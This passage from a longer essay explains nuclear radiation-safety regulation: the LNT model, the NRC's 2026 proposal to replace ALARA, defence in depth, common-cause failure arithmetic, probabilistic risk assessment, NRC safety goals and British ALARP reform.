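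In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon LNT, largely because of hormesis. The petitioners wanted to raise the public limit to match the one for workers and to end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists the bodies that supported keeping LNT, including the US National Academy of Sciences, the ICRP and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

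No study has confirmed the linear no-threshold (LNT) model at 1 millisievert, and none is likely to. But the worker data make a threshold as high as 100 millisieverts hard to defend. A much lower threshold would make little difference to a worker who accumulates tens of millisieverts over a career.

### Reducing doses below the limit

The NRC limits workers to 50 millisieverts a year and members of the public to 1 millisievert a year from licensed activities. (American documents use the rem, which equals 10 millisieverts.) If LNT is right, both doses carry some risk of cancer. Receiving the public limit every year for 70 years would add 0.35 percentage points to a person's 20 per cent risk of fatal cancer, and receiving the worker limit every year for 40 years would add about ten.

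Few people would accept that second figure in an ordinary job. The ICRP originally justified the worker limit by comparing nuclear work with other safe occupations, and it expected average doses to be about a tenth of the limit. It later recommended an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year, but the NRC declined to adopt that recommendation.

Average doses stay low partly because a second rule requires operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The ICRP used the phrase "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to stress what is reasonable. Britain's ALARP rule applies a similar idea to risks of every kind.

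Before a repair, the plant's radiation specialists estimate the dose workers will receive and look for ways to reduce it. Workers can practise on a model to finish faster, use longer-handled tools, or wait for short-lived radioactive material to decay. Afterwards, the specialists compare the doses recorded by the workers' badges with the estimate and use the result to plan the next job.

Regulators decide whether a reduction in exposure is worth its cost by putting a dollar value on each unit of dose avoided. The NRC calculates this by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per rem by the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The result is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or $520 for each millisievert that one person avoids. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, this is roughly $10 million for each death avoided.

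Suppose 20 workers have to replace a valve beside a radioactive pipe, and a temporary lead shield would reduce each worker's dose by 2 millisieverts. The total reduction is 40 person-millisieverts, which is worth $20,800. If the shield costs $15,000 to install, the company should install it, provided the people fitting it receive little dose themselves. If it costs $50,000, the company may reasonably do without it.

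This calculation adds up small doses across a group. The ICRP warned against doing this to predict deaths, but accepts it for comparing safety measures, where the purpose is to spend money consistently. The price still depends on LNT being accurate. If low doses are harmless, the company wastes its $15,000, and if they are twice as harmful as the model implies, the price should be twice as high.

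The NRC finds that the amounts American companies are willing to spend per person-rem vary widely and generally far exceed its own price of $5,200. The total dose to workers at an average American reactor is about 90% lower than in 1980, although better equipment and fewer repairs also contributed to the drop.

### The order and the NRC's proposal

Section 5(b) of Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider adopting "determinate radiation limits" instead. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order said LNT and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis and produced irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people against less radiation than they receive from nature.

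Natural radiation may cause cancers that nobody can prevent, but that is no reason to ignore those a company could prevent cheaply. The comparison with natural radiation is still useful for showing how small the doses from nuclear plants are. By Reason's figures, a resident within a few miles of a plant receives about 0.001 millisieverts a year from it, less than a thousandth of the natural dose.

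The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and some that private companies build in its programmes, acted first. It has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). Zhang reports that the department rewrote its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking process. Outsiders therefore had no formal opportunity to challenge its reasoning before the change took effect.

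The NRC released its own proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it formally two weeks later. The agency rejected the order's criticism of LNT. It called a linear model the most suitable basis for radiation protection and said that no alternative had enough scientific support to be used in regulation. It also declined to base its limits on a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer, because scientists do not agree that such a dose exists. The NRC's position on LNT may help the rule survive in court. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal analysis, points out that the NRC reached the same conclusion about LNT in 2021 and that little new evidence has appeared since.

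The NRC proposes to remove ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management", which sets specific duties at specific doses. As they do now, companies would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 millisievert a year and measure individual doses for those who might receive more than 5. Planned guidance would let a company decline further protection for workers if it cost more than $5,200 per person-rem of dose avoided. For the public, the company could ignore projected doses below 0.25 millisieverts a year and use the same cost test above that level.

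The main annual limits stay at 50 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public, but the proposal makes them more flexible. A company could plan for a worker to receive up to 100 millisieverts in one year, provided the total over five years did not exceed 250. The current rules already allow twice the annual limit in exceptional circumstances, but they require the company to establish the worker's lifetime dose record, and they cap the extra dose over a lifetime at five times the annual limit. Companies have not used this option since the NRC created it in 1991, which the NRC attributes to the paperwork.

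The NRC would also raise the level it uses to control routine radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year for the most exposed neighbour. On the linear model, 70 years of exposure adds a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 2,900 at the old level and 1 in 1,100 at the new one. A company that exceeded the new level could propose a higher one for itself, below the public limit, if it showed that reducing its emissions would cost too much.

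Existing plants have little need for the higher figure. In the studies behind the present figure, the Environmental Protection Agency examined air emissions from 412 facilities and found that most gave nearby people less than 0.01 millisieverts a year and none gave more than 0.1. New designs may benefit more, though a company that can meet the present figure cheaply would have less reason to do so.

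### Keeping the model and dropping the rule

LNT's claim about how radiation causes cancer is not enough to justify the ALARA rule, which also depends on how much a society will spend to avoid a small risk. A government could consistently keep LNT and drop ALARA. It could believe that every dose carries some risk and still decide that people must accept risks below a certain size, as Germany's Constitutional Court did with the residual risk from reactors.

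The NRC's reasons are harder to reconcile with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Under LNT, cutting a dose from 3 to 2 millisieverts prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 49 to 48, and the NRC puts the same monetary value on both reductions. Yet the NRC says the purpose of its graded approach is to make sure that nobody exceeds the limits. It also maintains that reducing public doses below the limit is not in itself necessary to protect health, although such reductions would prevent some cancers if LNT is right.

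The NRC can answer that preventing them goes beyond adequate protection, the level above which American law allows it to consider cost. But if cost is the reason, then to be consistent the NRC should require every dose reduction that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem. That would be ALARA with a fixed price, and it would remove most of the ambiguity the NRC complains about. The proposal doesn't require this, because it offers the price only as one acceptable way of complying.

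If 10,000 people each received the cut-off dose of 0.25 millisieverts, avoiding it would be worth $1.3 million a year at the NRC's own price, yet a dose just below the cut-off would need no analysis. The example is extreme, because companies calculate the dose for an imaginary neighbour with the most exposed home and diet, and real neighbours receive much less. The NRC can reasonably argue that risk estimates at such doses are too uncertain to be worth acting on. But then it is treating very small doses as if they were harmless, after rejecting a threshold for lack of evidence. It comes close to admitting this when it proposes to use "selected aspects" of the LNT model instead of applying it strictly.

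In a press release, the NRC (2026) described its limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects, which is fair for the public limit but harder to defend for the worker limit. A worker at the occupational limit would reach 100 millisieverts in two years, and INWORKS found an association with cancer even among workers whose lifetime total was lower. Without ALARA, the NRC would depend more heavily on a limit that the ICRP has considered too high since the early 1990s.

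### Clarity against caution

The NRC's strongest argument concerns how inspectors and companies apply ALARA. In 2021 the NRC insisted that ALARA required only reasonable efforts to reduce doses, not the lowest possible dose. It still holds that view, but says the reasonableness test has weakened in practice. Companies that fear enforcement adopt almost any measure, and inspectors may treat similar plants differently. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that generally supports nuclear power, has made the same complaint.

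The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to requiring drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50 or 25. Nieh's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* argues that the designer of a new reactor should know in advance what the regulator will require. This matters particularly for small reactors, because their designers have to decide how thick to make a wall before anyone has measured a dose.

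The comparison helps him less than it seems to. Many American states do have a second rule, which requires motorists to drive no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit. The rule is vague, and it exists because a single number cannot allow for fog or ice. ALARA similarly allows for differences between plants, since a reduction in exposure may be cheap at one and very expensive at another.

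Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that have protected people. He concedes that the rule is imperfect but says it has brought exposures down to very low levels. The NRC replies that companies may keep their existing programmes and that it expects no major changes at large plants. If so, the benefits will also be modest. The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's 90 or so power reactors, that would be roughly $100,000 per reactor.

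Specialists in radiation protection are more divided than the public argument suggests. Emily Caffrey of the University of Alabama at Birmingham prefers fixed numbers to the word "reasonable", and would accept 100 millisieverts in an occasional year but not every year. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University, interviewed in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), thinks people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but he faults the NRC for leaving out important studies that support LNT. He also doubts the expected savings, because workers who receive slightly higher doses, or believe they do, may demand higher pay.

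Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, an ICRP member, favours the graded approach but has the most serious objections to its details. She would start measuring individual doses at 1 millisievert a year instead of 5. She also sees no scientifically consistent way to extend annual limits without considering lifetime exposure. Under LNT, risk depends on the total dose, so a worker who repeatedly receives large doses at different plants could accumulate a substantial risk without exceeding any annual limit. Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make it harder to say that the workers had freely consented.

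The United States also belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that requires its members to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC argues that its graded approach meets this duty under another name. That is plausible if companies apply the cost test, but much less so if they merely stay below the limits.

Critics had until 31 August 2026 to comment, and the NRC (2026) refused a request for more time in a letter. The executive order called for final rules by 23 November. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date for the radiation rule. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December, so the companies it licenses must still follow ALARA. The Energy Department's reactors already operate without ALARA.

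## Layers of protection against failures nobody foresaw

Dose rules protect people from radiation when a reactor is working normally. To protect them from accidents, regulators rely mainly on defence in depth, which means using successive, independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. Engineers brought the idea into nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017).

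Reactor designers started with physical barriers. A water-cooled reactor has four between its fission products and the outside world: the ceramic fuel pellet, the metal tube around it, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment. These barriers need protection too. The metal tube, for example, survives only while water cools it, so designers added equipment and procedures to keep the barriers intact. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later arranged these measures in five levels, which Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, traces to a 1988 report. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by the agency's expert advisory group, explains the levels in detail.

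### One leak through five levels

Suppose a weld in a cooling pipe has a small flaw. The first level of defence is meant to prevent abnormal operation. The designer has chosen a tough steel and made the pipe thicker than the calculations require, and inspectors scan the welds when the reactor is shut down. They will probably find the flaw before it matters.

If a flaw in the weld goes unnoticed and the pipe begins to leak, the second level of protection is to control the abnormal operation. Instruments detect the loss of water and set off an alarm. Ordinary pumps replace the lost water while the operators shut the reactor down and send someone to repair the weld.

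If the pipe breaks before they can do so, the plant has an accident that its designers planned for. The third level is to control such accidents without damage to the core. Control rods drop into the reactor, emergency pumps inject water, and valves close the pipes that lead out of the containment. If the plant has lost its connection to the grid, diesel generators power the pumps. All this happens automatically, because people may make mistakes when several alarms have just sounded at once.

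If the emergency pumps don't start, the fourth level of protection is to limit a severe accident. Decay heat boils away the remaining water, but in most accidents the staff have substantial time before core damage becomes unavoidable. They can try to restart the pumps or bring in water from any source, including a fire engine. If the fuel melts anyway, their priority is to keep the containment intact by cooling it, releasing pressure through filters and preventing hydrogen from burning.

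The fifth level protects the public outside the plant if the containment leaks. The authorities measure the radioactivity, tell people to stay indoors or leave, and restrict the sale of local food. The IAEA's advisers wanted plans for these measures even at plants where the earlier levels should be enough, and said that dismissing the plans was "inconsistent with defence in depth".

In a real accident, a failure at one level can cause a failure at the next. At Three Mile Island in 1979, pumps used in normal operation stopped, pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve, part of the second level, opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because a gauge led them to believe that the reactor held too much water. The valve's failure had confused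 the people in charge of the next level, and the containment had to make up for both mistakes.

### The design basis and its supporting rules

The design basis is the set of accidents and natural hazards that a plant must by law be built to withstand. To compile it, designers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a power cut or an earthquake. They group similar events and design for the most demanding case in each group. The IAEA's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, requires a technical justification for leaving out any event designers have identified. The American legal definition, which NEI's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999) reproduces, also covers what each component must do and the values it must meet, such as how much water an emergency pump must deliver.

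No such list is complete. The NRC concedes in its general design criteria for reactors that the development of these criteria is "not yet complete", and it holds applicants responsible for safety matters that the criteria omit. Several other rules help a plant tolerate omissions.

The best-known rule of this kind is the single-failure criterion. The designer must assume that an accident happens and that any one component of the safety system also fails. A component counts as failed if it doesn't operate when it should, or if it operates when it shouldn't. If one pump is enough to cool the core after a pipe break, the plant needs at least two. Some plants have three or four, so that workers can repair one while the reactor runs. The designer doesn't have to explain why a pump would fail, so the rule also covers causes that nobody has thought of.

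Analysts must also make conservative assumptions. The traditional American method for calculating what happens after a pipe break assumes that the reactor was running 2 per cent above its licensed power and that the fuel gives off 20 per cent more decay heat than the standard figure of the time. If the fuel stays below its temperature limit even then, it should stay well below the limit in a real accident. This safety margin can make up for a mistake in the calculation or an effect the analysts left out.

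Margins are especially valuable where a slightly worse event would have far worse consequences, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect. Water that stops 10 centimetres below the top of a sea wall does no damage, but water that rises 10 centimetres above it may flood every generator behind it. The IAEA therefore requires that the equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large radioactive release be able to survive natural hazards worse than those in the plant's design basis.

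These rules help even when the list of accidents is incomplete, because a reactor can cause a disaster in only a few ways: the chain reaction gets out of control, the fuel loses its cooling, or radioactive material escapes. Safety systems guard against these outcomes whatever the cause. Emergency pumps replace lost water whether a weld cracked, a valve stuck or a crane dropped its load on a pipe. After Three Mile Island, the industry applied the same reasoning to its emergency procedures. Operators previously had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. The new procedures let them respond to symptoms, such as a falling water level, before they know the cause.

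The reasoning fails for a single event that defeats the later levels. If the thick steel vessel around the core suddenly burst, emergency pumps could not keep the fuel under water. Designers have no independent backup against this, so they guard against a burst with better steel, larger margins and regular inspections. The court in Freiburg had this danger in mind when it demanded a concrete mantle for the Wyhl reactor.

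### What independence is worth

Suppose an emergency pump fails to start once in 100 demands. If a plant has three such pumps and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (100 × 100 × 100).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables all the pumps at once, such as contaminated oil from a single delivery. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each pump fails in 1 in 100 demands, so a common-cause failure disables all three in 1 in 2,000. The chance that all three fail for separate reasons adds less than one in a million. The system is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested.

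| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

When some failures are shared, a third pump helps only slightly and a fourth hardly at all. Halving the proportion of shared failures would reduce the chance of losing every pump to 1 in 4,000, which no number of extra identical pumps could do.

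American plants do better than the illustrative 5 per cent. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that in groups of three identical components, about 0.5 per cent of failure events between 1997 and 2015 disabled all three, down from 0.9 per cent between 1991 and 2005. Each of these events disables three components, so they account for nearly 1.5 per cent of individual failures. At that rate, three components that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together about once in 7,000 demands, still about 140 times as often as if their failures were independent.

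That average covers very different kinds of equipment. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the starting estimates are 40 to 70 per cent lower than the average for pumps and two to three times higher for the strainers that filter incoming water. The higher estimates for strainers are unsurprising, since the same weeds or debris can reach all of them at once. American plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and only about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with fewer cases for estimating the remaining risk.

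Several countries therefore pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events in which a shared cause disabled or impaired two or more components. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed. Mistakes in designing or operating the equipment were the main causes of these complete failures, and manufacturing defects mattered less. One crew often maintains all the pumps in a group from one set of instructions, so a single misunderstanding can disable all of them. Chatri and colleagues suggest giving the work to different people.

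The two other main defences are physical separation, so that a fire in one room does not reach the next, and diversity, such as driving one pump with an electric motor and another with steam. Diversity protects better against a hidden design flaw, because two different designs are less likely to share it. However, it requires more spare parts and training, and very different machines may still depend on the same cable or stand in the path of the same flood, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed in 2011.

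A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had exposed the problem with cables in 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around the cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 of them and knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling systems, because the cables for supposedly independent systems ran close together. Nobody had noticed that the same small fire could damage several of these systems. Operators kept the core covered with ordinary pumps that were not designed for emergencies.

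The IAEA's advisers point out another advantage of multiple layers, which is that each component needs only moderate reliability, and people can check that by experience. About 300 starts without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a pump fails no more than once in 100 demands. Showing with the same confidence that a single pump fails no more than once in a million demands would take about 3 million starts. But tests of individual pumps cannot establish that their failures are independent, and the one-in-a-million figure for the pumps combined depends more on that assumption than on the quality of any one pump.

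### Is this precaution or prevention?

France's Environment Charter, which is part of the constitution, has separate articles for the prevention principle and the precautionary principle. ASN, France's nuclear regulator at the time, wrote in its report for 2024 that the prevention principle "underpins" defence in depth. Its reports for 2018 and 2020 both give the linear no-threshold model as an example of the precautionary principle.

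There is a good case that much of reactor safety falls outside precaution as COMEST defined it, because COMEST reserved the term for uncertainty that can't be quantified. Engineers understand how pipes crack and have measured how often pumps fail. Everyone also agrees that a melted core is dangerous, although nobody knows whether a dose of 1 millisievert causes any cancer.

The classification fits spare pumps better than it fits the rest of the system. ASN says that despite all the precautions taken, an accident "can never be completely ruled out". The European Environment Agency suggested using a variety of technologies as a measure against ignorance, and using different kinds of pumps applies that advice within a single plant. A containment and an evacuation plan also work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. If designers cannot test or inspect a component as well as they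 would like, the IAEA's design standard requires them to add margins or other precautions against "possible unanticipated failures", to which nobody can assign a probability.

Redundancy is mostly prevention, while diversity, margins and the last two levels are largely precaution against ignorance. An engineer who fully trusted the list of accidents and their probabilities would still install spare pumps, because pumps break down at a known rate. But she would see little reason to strengthen a plant against floods worse than the worst on her list, or to plan an evacuation for an accident that her figures had all but excluded. Those measures make sense mainly to someone who suspects that the list or the figures are wrong.

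The harm from an unforeseen reactor failure is scientifically plausible, as COMEST requires, even though nobody has a hypothesis about how the failure would happen. Decay heat and fission products are well understood, and reactors have already come close to disaster, or reached it, by routes their designers had missed. This is much stronger evidence than a general fear of the unknown.

The classification matters for small modular reactors, which companies plan to make largely in factories and often install in groups. If the outer levels were only prevention, a low enough estimated chance of an accident would justify removing them. Some designers hope for looser restrictions on where they can build, partly because their reactors rely on passive cooling, which needs no pumps and tends to fail gradually. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024),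 also by the advisory group, keeps all five levels for these reactors but says the smallest may need much less at the outer ones. It also warns that very small probabilities are difficult to validate.

A better argument for relaxing the outer levels is that a small reactor contains less radioactive material, which limits the damage whatever the cause. But this argument assumes that only one reactor fails. Several reactors on the same site may share a control room or a pool of cooling water, and one earthquake could damage them all.

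Designers need more than one layer because they can't foresee every failure, but that reasoning sets no obvious limit on the number of layers. Every layer costs money, needs maintenance and can itself fail, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island. The IAEA's advisers would match the number and strength of the layers to the amount of radioactive material and how easily it could spread, and would take economic and social factors into account when limiting severe accidents. A regulator also needs to estimate the risk that remains with the existing layers to judge whether another is worth adding.

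## Numerical safety goals: turning uncertainty into estimated risk

A regulator deciding whether a reactor needs another layer of protection has to know how often the existing layers will fail together. In the early decades of nuclear power, nobody could estimate this credibly. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

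Later estimates differed greatly, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the mid-1960s, a contractor working from sparse operating records concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two such accidents a year. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The commission's staff considered these figures useless.

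Nuclear accidents are too rare for analysts to measure their frequency directly, so probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, which engineers can measure. Analysts use these rates to estimate how often failures will coincide and damage the core. If the estimate is credible, the uncertainty has become a risk, which the regulator can address through prevention instead of precaution.

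### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full assessment of this kind. The study employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The commission's leaders hoped it would reassure the public, and one commissioner, James Ramey, joked that he would oppose it if it showed the loss of a single life.

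Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. Suppose in every 1,000 times an emergency pump is needed, its motor fails to start 3 times, its valve sticks 2 times, and its power supply fails 5 times. Adding these gives the pump a failure rate of about 1 in 100, which the analyst enters in the event tree.

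In its August 1974 draft, the team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that officials had been quoting. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the large accidents designers had concentrated on. The NRC, which had since taken over as regulator, published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, it put the chance that someone living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

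A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and reported in 1978. Rasmussen's team had stated that its probabilities were accurate to within about a factor of five. Lewis's group praised the method but concluded that these error bounds were "greatly understated". The team often had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures properly, and had used some questionable statistics. Lewis's group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis repeated this point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

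In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the criticism. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still let its staff use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, since an error that affects both sides of a comparison distorts the result less. An industry analysis, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, maintained that the study's figures probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by less than a factor of four.

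The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks after Hendrie's statement. It combined a small leak with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had ranked among the main dangers. The team's study had been useful for finding a reactor's weak points, despite any errors in its estimate of total risk.

### Working through an event tree

Suppose the pumps supplying a reactor with water stop once every ten years. An emergency system should then start, but it fails once in 100 demands. Its backup fails once in 50. If both fail, the core is damaged, and the containment then fails early in one case out of ten.

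| What happens after the fault | Calculation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| First system works | 0.1 × 0.99 | About once in 10 years |
| First system fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.98 | About once in 1,000 years |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.9 | About once in 56,000 years |
| Both fail, containment fails early | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 | Once in 500,000 years |

The last two rows together give a core damage frequency of once in 50,000 years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can evacuate, happens once in 500,000 years.

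*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, gives the benchmarks for comparison. The NRC wants core damage less often than once in 10,000 years and a large early release less often than once in 100,000 years. For new designs, it has also used the target that containment should fail in no more than a tenth of core-damage accidents. The example's frequencies are one-fifth of the first two benchmarks, and it only just meets the third.

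However, this tree covers only one fault, and a full assessment adds up the results for a great many. This fault alone accounts for a fifth of the allowance for core damage. In 1985 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported a rule of thumb that no single issue or accident should account for more than about a tenth of any numerical objective.

The calculation also assumes that the second system is just as reliable when the first has failed. If one in ten of the first system's failures also disables the second, the second fails in nearly 12 per cent of the cases where the first has failed, rather than 2 per cent. Core damage then happens about once in 8,500 years, and this link between the two systems is enough to make the plant miss the benchmark.

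### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry urged the agency to explain how safe it thought reactors should be. The advisory committee produced a trial set of goals in 1980. It proposed giving large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as roughly 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this weighting out of the policy it adopted in August 1986.

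Under that policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of any individual. The risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, or at least comparable to it. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
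- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

A current method for assessing new reactor designs translates these goals into yearly risk limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. If cancer from other causes kills 2,000 of every million people each year, the plant may add no more than two deaths to that total.

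The NRC's 0.1 per cent figure limits the size of the added cancer risk, not the chance that there is any. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals for regulating advanced AI, misstates it as a requirement that a developer show its reactor has a "<0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks" for people nearby. A reactor that was certain to raise its neighbours' cancer risk by 0.05 per cent would meet the NRC's objective but fail Miotti's version. A reactor with a 1 in 2,000 chance of giving every neighbour cancer would pass Miotti's version, but it would far exceed the NRC's limit if that chance recurred each year.

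The NRC adopted the goal mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough for reactors in general, whereas Miotti presents it as a condition for building a reactor. In 1990 the commissioners said risk estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to be used as licensing requirements.

The NRC uses the benchmarks for core damage and early release as stand-ins for the health objectives because the benchmarks are easier to calculate. Its 1986 policy also proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million years. The staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

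Both health objectives concern the risk to an individual, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as an identical plant in a thinly populated county. Neither covers land contamination, so an accident that forced a whole region to evacuate but gave nobody a fatal dose might have little effect on whether a plant meets them. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl, but in 2000 they advised against a goal for land contamination, partly because the tools for predicting it were too weak. The commissioners considered the question again after Fukushima and decided in 2013 to update their cost-benefit guidance instead.

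### Tolerable risk and gross disproportion in Britain

British regulators use numerical limits too, but a company that meets them must still look for ways to reduce the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, set out the framework in 1988 after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. It considered a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, normally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

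The legal test dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse underground. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the test to any reasonably foreseeable harm, even if it has never happened. ONR also ignores whether a particular company can afford the precaution, so an operator cannot offer less safety because it has less money.

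The law gives no figure for gross disproportion. In evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, the regulator suggested that, to protect workers, a company should spend up to three times the value of the benefit. For the public, the multiple would range from two when the risk is low to ten when it is high.

For example, the lead shield discussed earlier prevents $20,800 worth of exposure at the NRC's price. If the shield cost $50,000, an American company could reasonably refuse to buy it. A British company using the same valuation and a multiple of three would have to install it, because the company would be required to spend up to $62,400. The multiple builds some precaution into the cost-benefit calculation by allowing for the risk to be larger than estimated.

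Companies usually avoid this calculation by showing that they follow "relevant good practice", meaning standards and methods the regulator already accepts for similar hazards.

### The 2025 review and the response

The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce panel led by the economist John Fingleton, criticises how companies and regulators apply ALARP. The panel found that both sides were risk-averse and that safety cases had become so long and technical that their users could no longer pick out what mattered. One company told the panel that it had rejected a modular construction method partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove. The method could have saved substantial time and money, and the regulator said nobody had asked about it.

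The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quotes the panel's complaint that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet". If one company adopts a stricter method, inspectors may start to treat it as good practice and expect it from everyone, even if the risk has not changed. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation had proved more dangerous.

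The panel wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. Companies and regulators would then presume that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. Out-Law News reports that ministers would issue statutory directions to regulators on how to interpret ALARP.

The panel also made a recommendation about gross disproportion, a test that Lord Mance called an unjustified gloss on the words of the statute when the Supreme Court examined it in 2011. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that the recommendation has implications well beyond nuclear power because the same duty applies to other employers.

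Elected ministers have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the public should accept. But the British government also promotes and helps to finance new reactors, so it has an interest in a lenient definition of acceptable risk. The proposed presumption would also make regulation depend more on the calculated risk being accurate. A company that has to keep looking for improvements may find a hazard its analysts missed, and it has less reason to look if a low estimate is enough to satisfy the regulator.

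The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), issued two days after the review appeared, reminds companies and regulators that ALARP does not mean reducing risk regardless of cost. The guidance creates no new requirements, but it says they should put less effort into proving safety where the risk is small, agree when "enough evidence is enough", and watch for cautious assumptions that accumulate through an analysis until the result bears little relation to the real danger. The warning about cautious assumptions is fair, though they also provide a plant's safety margins.

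The prime minister accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations the same week, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). An implementation plan followed in March 2026. In the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, ministers promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 without compromising safety.

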